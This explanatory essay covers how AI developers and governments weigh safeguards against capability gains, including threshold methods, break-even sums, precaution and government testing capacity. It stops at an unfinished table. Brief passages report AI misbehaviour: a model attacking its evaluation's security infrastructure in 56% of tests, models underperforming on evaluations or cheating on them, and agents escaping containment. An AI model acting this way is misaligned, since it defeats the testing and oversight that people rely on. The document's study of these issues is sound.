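# How governments and AI companies weigh safeguards against capability development, and the institutional capacity it takes

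## What is being decided, and why no method settles it

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or come close to the most capable ones in existence. The few companies that build them, and the governments that oversee those companies, must decide whether to train, release, restrict or delay each model. The abilities that make a model useful are often the ones that make it dangerous. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help a criminal break into it. There is no agreed method for weighing safety against lost progress, so companies and governments decide using the test results, staff and rules they have at the time.

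A company may test a new model for dangerous abilities and get unclear results. For example, its testers may be unable to show that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, but also unable to rule it out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, several developers were in this position in 2025 and released their models with additional safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because, as it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it could not rule out hacking abilities at the level it classes as critical. A company in this position can release the model, restrict it, delay it or stop.

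### What each option costs, and who pays

Releasing a model does no harm if the dangerous ability turns out to be absent. If it is present, most of the people harmed had no part in the decision, such as the patients of a hospital whose network goes down or the people who catch a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a typical market failure, since a company that does not bear the harm has less reason to spend money on preventing it. A company that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) also cannot undo the release, because anyone can download and run them and nobody can recall them.

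Restrictions also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its extra checks would sometimes slow or stop honest work, including defensive cybersecurity and some long-running tasks with no obvious link to security. Some of the people who lose access would therefore have fixed flaws before attackers reached them. Safeguards also use the developer's computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI put the overhead of its new internal monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

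When a release is delayed, the developer loses revenue and perhaps its place in the market, and everyone else goes without the model for some weeks or months. The benefit depends on what people do with the time. Two months of testing and security work may change whether the model should be released, but waiting alone leaves that question open.

Stopping a model's release is the most expensive option, and it is less safe than it looks. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that shelves one loses that money and whatever good the model would have done. The model stays on the company's servers, where a thief could copy it or it could cause damage itself during testing. OpenAI counts unauthorised action by the model as a danger during internal development as well as after release. A competitor may also release something similar a month later.

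Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from an AI system, such as testing, monitoring, access limits, security and delay. Capability development is the work that makes AI systems more able or brings them into wider use. Many safeguards can be strengthened without reducing capability development. For example, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in a hacking evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests. A later model, Astra, never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. That difference matters as much to a customer who wants an agent to do its assigned job as it does to a regulator. Security also serves both safety and commercial interests, because measures that keep a model's weights from criminals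 also keep them from competitors.

People often add trust to this list, but the evidence for it is thinner. Bengio and colleagues observe, plausibly, that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and slow adoption. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council for *Between Niti and Nyaya*, and one said "we had to have trust to move forward". The interviews cover only one state, whose council was mostly concerned with AI in public services. The researchers also suggest, without having shown that it occurs, that a published plan and an inventory of AI systems may win the public's trust before anyone affected by those systems has a way to challenge them. If so, visible safeguards could earn trust whether or not they work.

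The remaining safeguards are refusing requests, withholding access and waiting. These do limit capability, so somebody has to weigh the protection they offer against the capability lost.

### Why the weighing has no settled method

The worst harms in these decisions have not happened, so there is no observed failure rate for them. Even a long record without a catastrophe is limited evidence of safety. If each of a hundred frontier model releases carried the same independent risk $p$ of catastrophe, the chance that none caused one would be $(1-p)^{100}$, which stays above 5% for any $p$ up to about 3%. A hundred releases without a catastrophe therefore could not rule out a 3% risk per release, which would be far too high. Each generation is also more capable than the last, so past releases are weaker evidence about the next one than this formula implies. In mature safety-critical industries,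 engineers often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

Companies and governments rely heavily on testing in place of a track record, but tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities. Scores can be too high because many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions that a model can answer through shortcuts, and because a model may have seen the problems in its training data. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried that the training data had contaminated this result, so it built a second set from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra did very well on that too. Tests can also miss an ability. Researchers have seen models underperform on evaluations in experiments,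 and models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

Good benchmark scores also do not carry over reliably to real-world use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

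More access to the developer helps evaluators but does not remove the uncertainty. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, examined internal evidence at the developer Anthropic on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible readings, and the redactions covered most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Outsiders therefore get the conclusion without most of the evidence for it. Measurement may not get easier with time. Later the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

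Even if someone produced a trustworthy probability, people would still disagree about what to do with it. They would have to decide how many months of faster drug research or better software security justify a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a mass-casualty attack. Two people can accept the same number and want opposite things if one expects large gains from AI and the other expects mostly to bear its accidents. Bengio and colleagues note that acceptable levels of risk may vary between regions, and that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. Some companies count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already create. A model can look harmless by that measure while the total danger from all such models keeps growing, and a company cannot determine from test data whether to count marginal or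 total risk.

A firm that holds a model back for more testing may also lose customers to a less careful firm, and governments face similar pressure when they regard AI as a matter of national strength. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI had revised its published safety policy so that it would consider releasing a model it judged a "critical risk" if another lab had already released a similar one. This makes some sense, because one company's restraint protects fewer people once a similar model is out. But if every company reasons this way, the least cautious one sets the standard for all. A company therefore can't settle whether to release a model by assessing that model alone, because the answer also depends on what its competitors do next.

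Organisations can respond with a codified approach, a decision procedure written in advance with stated triggers, duties or limits, or they can judge each model or event on its facts. Written procedures fall behind because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Some rules, for instance, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computing power when the model answers, which such a threshold does not count. Companies also struggle to keep their own policies current. OpenAI first published its safety policy in December 2023, and by August 2026 it was writing that it needed a broader approach than the current version.

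Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, concludes that public bodies should write rules that impose stricter controls when certain abilities or incidents appear, and should review those rules every three or six months. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of speed, though Xavier acknowledges that he has not tested it. It also leaves open where to set the triggers, a decision that still involves the unknown probabilities and the disagreement over values.

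### Collingridge's dilemma

The timing problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described it in a 1980 book. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and slow.

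*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains why control gets harder in terms of who gains and who loses. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and concrete and to go to particular people, while the harms tend to arrive late and spread thinly over everyone. So by the time anyone understands the harms, the technology has owners, customers and workers with an interest in keeping it, and the victims are not organised in the same way.

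A frontier model goes through the same sequence quickly. Before release, a few executives can withhold it, but they have only test results to go on. After release, users supply far better evidence, but businesses have started to build on the product. Bengio and colleagues call policymakers' version of this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Collingridge worried that society would lose control while it waited, and the evidence dilemma adds that people may get hurt in the meantime.

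Societies have controlled new technologies before, which would be impossible if the dilemma held strictly. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites industrial pollution, civil aviation and nuclear power as dangers that societies have managed fairly well. Control has been easier where people already understood how the harm comes about, even if the technology was new. It has been harder for what the article calls "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", which is close to a definition of general-purpose AI. Frontier models belong only partly in this harder group. Security engineers know a great deal about how an attacker gets from a software flaw to a stolen database, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what happens when millions of people hand over parts of their judgement to the same few models.

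Collingridge also proposed remedies, but Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers constantly cite the dilemma and engage little with the rest of his work. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer choices they could correct later, pick technologies that tolerate error, and watch for the point when a technology becomes entrenched. For the company with the unclear test result, his advice favours a small first release over a large one and counts heavily against publishing the weights, but it does not settle when to expand the release.

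### Who decides, and what they need

Company executives make most of these decisions, though their boards can in principle overrule them. In the United States, the White House sets federal policy, and in 2026 it intervened in releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. Sometimes a company approaches the government first. A White House official said OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

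The US federal government's AI testing centre is CAISSI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, was first renamed in June 2025, to CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its current remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests and researches advanced AI for the British government, and its evaluations appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the review by Bengio and colleagues, gives 2 August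 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. US states also pass AI laws. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a count of these laws that rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, and Congress has not overridden them.

Any of these bodies needs four things to make a decision of this kind and see it through:

1. A way to weigh the safeguard against its cost, such as a cost-benefit calculation or a fixed limit on risk. Without one, a test result does not point to any action.
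2. Evidence, and people able to judge how much the evidence is worth.
3. Someone with the authority to choose, and to settle the quarrel between those who want to ship and those who want to wait.
4. A record of the decision, or a rule that governs it, so that staff can carry it out and outsiders can check it.

The four are in this order because the way of weighing determines which evidence is worth collecting, and a person with authority needs evidence to decide without guessing. All four come from institutional capacity, meaning the staff, money, authority, information and procedures that let an organisation make a decision and carry it out.

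Governments seem to find it easier to obtain authority than to gather evidence or follow through. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led an assessment of how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation and worse on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The assessment used only public information, so it may miss testing that governments keep secret. Even at CAISI the methods are unfinished. The company with the unclear test result needed to know its model's "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person could manage without it. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring this.

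Written rules do not provide the missing capacity. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. A council member in North Carolina told them that the state had paced some commitments to what its staff could manage. They also quote a remark from the same interviews about the difference in authority between a plan and a budget: "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates".

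## Ways to weigh a safeguard against its cost

A company or regulator can use five methods to weigh a safeguard against the capability it would hold back. Expected cost-benefit analysis needs the most information, because it requires a number for every harm, benefit and probability. Break-even analysis needs the same numbers except the probability of harm. Risk thresholds and capability thresholds are limits set in advance. Precaution means holding back until more evidence arrives.

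### Expected cost-benefit analysis

The analyst lists the possible outcomes of each option, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Robinson, of Harvard's Center for Health Decision Science, notes that US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. The Biden administration finalised an update to the guidance for these assessments in November 2023, and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025.

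The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), applied the method to the largest version of the question: how much risk of human extinction would faster growth justify? In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by $g = 10\%$ for each year that society uses it, and each year of use carries a probability $\delta$ of ending humanity. Jones measures the value of a year of life, $v$, as a multiple of a year's consumption. For the average American it is about 6, or roughly $250,000 against $40,000. Another year of AI then costs $\delta \times v$ and gains $g$, so society should stop when

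$$v = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

People value their lives more as they get richer, so $v$ rises while the AI runs. If $\delta$ is 1%, society should stop the AI when $v$ reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption stops adding to people's wellbeing. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption in which this happens slowly, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit tails off somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If $\delta$ is 2%, $g/\delta$ is 5, which is below the starting value of $v$, 6, so society should never start. Jones says he made up both values of $\delta$, yet under logarithmic utility the choice between them determines whether society should run the AI for 40 years or not at all.

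Jones also calculated the largest one-off extinction risk that society should accept in return for AI. With risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10% a year, the limit is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1%, because wellbeing has a ceiling in this version of the model. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the limit rises to 29%, because the added years of life directly offset those that extinction might take away. This higher limit depends heavily on a medical advance that nobody has made. Jones left out safety research that could lower the risk while society waits. *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs*, an online follow-up, added the option of a pause, and its author reported in August 2025 that a coding error had hidden cases in which some pause was optimal.

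*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) takes the development of AI as given and estimates how much to spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% extinction risk over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, and with no value placed on future generations, the optimal budget is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones reran the calculation 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The optimal budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

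Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without special concern for the far future, supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. The case for spending more than almost nothing seems fairly strong, but the specific amounts seem less reliable, and a company can't use them to decide whether to hold a model back for two months.

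### Break-even analysis

An analyst who cannot defend a probability can instead calculate how high it would have to be. Let a safeguard cost $C$. Let the harm cost $L$ if it happens, with probability $p$, and let the safeguard remove a fraction $r$ of that probability. The expected saving is $p \times r \times L$, so the safeguard pays when

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}.$$

A company might consider a delay to strengthen a model's defences against misuse. In this example, which uses invented figures, the delay would cost $300 million and halve the chance of a harm that would cost $50 billion. The delay breaks even if the chance of harm without it is 1.2%, which is $300 million divided by $25 billion, half the cost of the harm. Directors who estimate that chance at 2% and those who estimate it at 10% can therefore both vote for the delay.

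RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied this logic to AI in October 2025, in a report on what would have to be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs. Jones's 2025 model contains a break-even test too. By his approximation, spending nothing is right only when

$$\xi \times T \times W < 1,$$

where $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, $T$ is the number of years available and $W$ is what people would pay to be rid of that risk, in years of GDP. His baseline gives $0.5 \times 10 \times 0.6 = 3$. The extinction risk would therefore have to be about a third of his assumed 1% before spending nothing made sense.

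The method fails when the remaining inputs are guesses as well. The fraction $r$ is especially hard to pin down. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, describe the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes as uncertain, and they turned to a panel of 24 American experts for judgements. In the invented example, modest changes to the inputs move the break-even chance a long way:

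| Change to the example | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| Users lose a further $300 million from the delay | 2.4% |
| Only a quarter of the harm is marginal | 4.8% |
| The delay removes a tenth of the risk instead of half | 6% |
| The company counts only the $1 billion it would have to pay itself | 60% |

### Marginal risk

If attackers could do three quarters of the damage with other available models and tools, only the remaining quarter is marginal. Holding the new model back would prevent $12.5 billion of the $50 billion in damage, and the break-even chance rises from 1.2% to 4.8%. A company that puts the chance at 3% should delay if it counts all the damage and release if it counts only the marginal part.

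Counting only marginal risk is correct for a decision about one model if the analyst uses the right baseline. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, generally favour marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They want it expressed in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But they find it unclear whether the baseline should include the company's own earlier models or only those of its competitors, and whether it should include models that competitors have not yet released.

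When companies include rivals' expected releases in their estimates of marginal risk, two careful companies can both release even though both delaying would be better. Suppose they have near-identical models, and releasing either one without the delay creates the full 3% chance of the $50 billion harm. If both delay, they spend $600 million together and save an expected $750 million. But each expects the other to release, and a company that delays alone spends $300 million and prevents nothing. Each can truthfully report a marginal risk of about zero, and both release. OpenAI's published policy raises the same difficulty because it makes an allowance for a rival's earlier release.

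Timing complicates the baseline further. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) analyzes the release of a model's weights by comparing the yearly loss from delay with the harm avoided. If the weights are withheld, defenders may get early access through a selective release, find a substitute later, or go without. Attackers may also find substitutes. Withholding is worth least when attackers find a substitute quickly and defenders don't.

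### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. The organisation estimates the risk and, if it exceeds the limit, adds safeguards and estimates again. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Many industries set two limits on risk and take cost into account between them. An activity above the upper limit may not go ahead. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, a standard called "as low as reasonably practicable". This standard is stricter than break-even. At a 0.9% chance of harm, the delay in the example would save an expected $225 million and cost $300 million. The delay fails the break-even test, but few people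 would call its cost grossly disproportionate, so an operator between the limits would probably have to delay.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in a company setting the limit before it has its test results. The company will find it harder to argue afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. It can measure the risks from hacking and biological weapons in one unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. It is also free to choose the cheapest measures that reduce the risk.

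With a risk threshold, the pressure shifts to the risk estimate, because everyone involved knows which number would delay the launch. Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking the risk into steps and giving each to a different assessor, so that one judges whether an attacker could acquire a pathogen and another whether the attacker could release it. This makes it harder to manipulate the total, but the estimates still rest mostly on modelling and opinion, so the researchers would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them.

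Someone also has to choose the limit and the period it covers. Most regulators seem to have copied other industries or countries, and many have ended up with the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, accepted levels range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. A limit that counts only harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

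The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has offered a cap for AI of 1% existential risk per company per month as an example. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that a monthly risk of 1% adds up to about 11% over a year. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public. That limit is about a thousandth of the yearly risk the AI cap would allow. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that global governance efforts have not agreed on risk tolerances for AI, and argue that deciding how much harm is acceptable requires democratic deliberation.

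### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through acquiring a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before going further.

A capability threshold is easier to check than a risk threshold because a tester can set the model tasks and score its answers, and a second team can repeat the test. A risk estimate also requires facts about the outside world, such as how many people want to carry out an attack, how competent they are and how well their targets can defend themselves. Koessler and colleagues note that neither companies nor governments have all the information needed, because companies know their models' abilities and use, while governments have the intelligence about attackers.

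For the same reasons, a model's ability is only a proxy for risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model passes the threshold for helping with the attack in the example, and that each group that tries has a 0.3% chance of success. For the same test score, the chance of harm is about 3% if ten groups try, which justifies the delay, but 0.3% if only one does, which does not.

A threshold can therefore be too strict or too loose. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict and hold back models that would do little damage. Thresholds for hacking and biology may also correspond to very different levels of risk without anyone intending it.

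The proposed remedy is to derive the capability threshold from a risk threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps the ways a capability could lead to harm. It uses that map to estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards, and sets the threshold there. Staff can then test each new model against the threshold without repeating the whole risk estimate. This works only if someone updates the map when circumstances change, for instance when attackers obtain a strong model that anyone can download.

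The burden of proof matters as much as the level. A company with an unclear test result could release its model under a rule that applies only when testers show a dangerous ability, but not under one that applies whenever they cannot rule it out. OpenAI slowed Astra because testers could not rule out such an ability.

Training compute, the amount of computing used to build a model, is even easier to measure. But it is a proxy for ability, which is a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to decide which models need a closer look.

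### Precaution and waiting for information

In its simplest form, precaution means delaying an activity until somebody shows that it is safe enough. A credible possibility of severe harm is sufficient to justify the delay, which has no fixed length. The weakness of this approach is that the proof may never come, while the losses from waiting keep growing. A more useful version is based on what the company would learn during the delay and how much that knowledge is worth.

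If the chance of harm for the company with the $300 million delay is equally likely to be 0.4% or 3%, the average is 1.7%. That is above the break-even chance, so without further information the company should delay. At 3%, the delay saves an expected $750 million, for a net gain of $450 million. At 0.4%, it saves an expected $100 million, for a net loss of $200 million. Always delaying therefore gains $125 million on average.

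If the company had a perfect test to show which figure is true, it would delay only if the figure was 3%, and its average gain would rise to half of $450 million, or $225 million. That is $100 million more than without the test, because the company would avoid a wasteful delay half the time, so the test is worth $100 million. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth only $35 million. Below about 69% accuracy, a test is worth nothing, because the company should delay whatever the result.

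A test has value only if some result would change the decision. If only a quarter of the harm is marginal, the delay saves at most $187.5 million, even at the 3% chance. The company should then release the model whatever the test shows, so even a perfect test has no value for this decision.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extended the logic of waiting to a whole economy. In their model, each sector chooses when to move from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In their worked example, the new technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to switch back and would suffer damage of one to five times their output. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability of one, which falls to about 8% after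 20 years. A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back.

In this model, it is best to adopt the new technology slowly and speed up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60. Adoption should be slower here when the technology improves faster because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, while delay loses little of the benefit when so much of it lies far in the future. When damage is small compared with output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

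These results depend heavily on how people learn. In the model, they learn as time passes, at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replies that if regulators discover harms only through real use, faster adoption is generally better, because the harms surface sooner and people can react. The case is stronger if they can reverse the adoption. Dangers differ in how people can learn about them and in whether adoption can be reversed. People have to use a chatbot before anyone learns how it affects them, but a laboratory can test a model's hacking ability before release, and a company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.

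*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It shows that a regulator that does not know what the firm knows or wants gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may scale up in each period and changes as evidence comes in. This is also the only rule of its kind that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. But to set the cap, the regulator must first work out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself, which requires all the same inputs as cost-benefit analysis. The model also has only one firm, so it does not account for rivals that could exploit that firm's restraint.

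A small trial is another way to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how businesses adopt AI, treats a pilot as a way to buy knowledge before deciding on a larger commitment. In the model, waiting also leaves that decision open but builds no ability inside the organisation. For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent to a pilot is a release to a few vetted users.

Delay can also give researchers time to make the model safer, but how much safer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan modelled a developer that must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling close to 1% without falling more than 12 months behind its full-speed schedule. In his scenario, the final model's risk without safety work is about 57 times the ceiling, so research must halve it nearly six times. That takes at least 17.2 months with every chip devoted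 to safety, out of a maximum of 30. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

If research is productive enough, the developer can work on safety first and then follow its original development schedule, using a smaller share of its growing computing power. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. The 75% figure and the assumed productivity both rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the scenario is better evidence of how the two promises interact than of how large the danger is.

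### What the sums leave out

A company that would pay only $1 billion of the $50 billion harm has no financial reason to delay unless the chance of harm reaches 60%, because people outside the company bear the rest. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, firms likewise adopt the technology too early because they count only their own losses. A tax equal to the expected damage that each firm ignores would correct this, but the government would need a damage estimate for every sector. A cruder rule that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date can still improve on leaving firms alone. Gans, in a separate study of the direction of innovation, finds that making firms liable for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand in many scenarios. Liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds the firm's worth, because a company worth $20 billion cannot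 pay for $50 billion of damage.

Expected values also equate a 1.2% chance of losing $50 billion with a certain loss of $600 million, though a government might easily absorb a $600 million loss and never recover from a $50 billion one. Jones's risk-aversion coefficient captures some of this difference, but his models still treat a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse because nobody would be left to rebuild. Irreversible choices need a wider margin of benefit over cost even when the stakes are smaller. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* draws on the established economic result that a firm facing an uncertain, irreversible investment should generally demand more than a barely positive return, because committing now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. By that reasoning, a company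 should not publish a model's weights merely because the chance of harm is slightly below 1.2%.

Two tests can also make the same mistakes. In the example, a second test that is right 80% of the time adds $20 million of value if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If both use the same flawed set of questions, the second adds nothing, though two matching reports may make the company more confident than it should be. Layered safeguards have the same problem. Two safeguards that each stop half of all attacks will together let a quarter through if they fail independently, but half if the attacks that get past one also get past the other.

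Disagreement over $p$ is the hardest of these to fix. Jones started from a 1% risk of extinction in his spending model, Acemoglu and Lensman from a 20% risk of a broader kind of disaster, and Gan from a 75% risk of losing control of AI. The figures differ partly because they describe different events and partly because there is no data. In the worked example, averaging 0.4% and 3% makes sense for one person who is unsure between them. If half the directors firmly believe the first figure and half the second, none of them believes the average, and using it amounts to giving each side equal votes. A test can settle the matter only if both sides agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Otherwise the decision depends on whose estimate counts. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should eventually set the acceptable level of risk because they have the most legitimacy to do so, but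 regulators would still need staff who can tell a sound estimate from a convenient one.

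## Technical expertise inside government

A government that sets a limit on risk needs people who can tell whether a model exceeds it. In-house technical experts are government employees who choose and run tests of AI systems, interpret the results, question the developer's account, and tell a minister or president what remains unknown. A mistake at any of these steps affects the decision, and a government without such experts usually cannot detect it.

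### From a test to a decision

Different tests can lead officials to different conclusions about a model's hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses two kinds, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice for its cyber team. Capture-the-flag exercises are puzzles in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model has to link many such steps together, as a real intruder would. A model might solve most of the puzzles and still fail in the simulated network. Officials who saw only the puzzle scores would then overestimate what the model can do alone, while those who saw only the network scores might miss how much it could help a skilled attacker who already knows the way around. Without technical staff, officials have to rely on whichever tests the developer chose to report.

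To measure a model's ability alone, testers also need a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. The public version refuses many of them, so testing it measures ability and safeguards together. Testers also need enough computing power for many long attempts, and they need both before release if the result is to affect the release. UK AISI tests leading models before release, and its *About* page lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Testing before release still does not catch every risk. Peter Wallich, a former UK AISI adviser, argues in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that some risks appear only once companies and agencies are using a system.

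Testing dangerous models can itself be dangerous, so a government that does it needs good security engineers as well as good evaluators. LawAI (2026), a research institute for AI law, lists UK AISI with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the organisations that disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026.

Interpreting a weak result takes some statistics. Suppose a model fails in all 20 attempts to take over a simulated network. At 95% confidence, that rules out only success rates above about 14%. If the true rate were 5%, an attacker who could make 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

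If a model succeeds in 0 out of 20 attempts, an expert would ask for more attempts and check how far each one got, whereas an official without training might conclude that the model is safe. Twenty attempts that stall at the first step are more reassuring than 20 that fail at the last. The expert would also know that the calculation assumes the attempts are independent and other networks are about as hard as the one tested. NIST has published guidance recommending that evaluators state the statistical model behind their analysis. High scores also need checking, because models sometimes cheat in evaluations. UK AISI's cyber team investigates such cases.

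Developers know far more about their models than any government does, and a minister without expert staff can only compare one company's claims with another's. An expert can ask a developer how many attempts it gave the model on a test, which version it tested and whether the test problems had leaked into the training data. If the answers are unconvincing, a government with its own testers can run the test again. Challenging a developer takes some nerve as well as skill, and the Civil Service's *Director AISI*, a 2026 advert for the institute's next director, lists experience of "holding difficult positions with senior stakeholders where evidence demands it".

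The last step is to explain what the tests have not settled. On 28 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the chief executive of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind. The AI Security Institute (2026) sent him a letter dated the following day, so he had his own staff's assessment as well as the companies'. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it remained "highly uncertain". It also told him there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

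Burnham quoted the uncertainty when he addressed a parliamentary committee on 30 November, and his office published the letter the same day. He was less cautious in his own conclusion that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and he used the letter to support a call for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027. Uncertainty this broad is a reasonable basis for more testing and independent verification, which governments can start now, but it is of little help in deciding whether to delay a particular model.

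### Four bodies compared

The US centre has far less money than the British one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. If each employee cost $250,000 a year with overheads, an illustrative figure, the allocation would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. UK AISI reports £66 million a year in funding and has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute, nearly twice its annual funding.

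The bodies also differ in what they can demand from developers and what they tell the public.

| Body | Access to models | Power over developers | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
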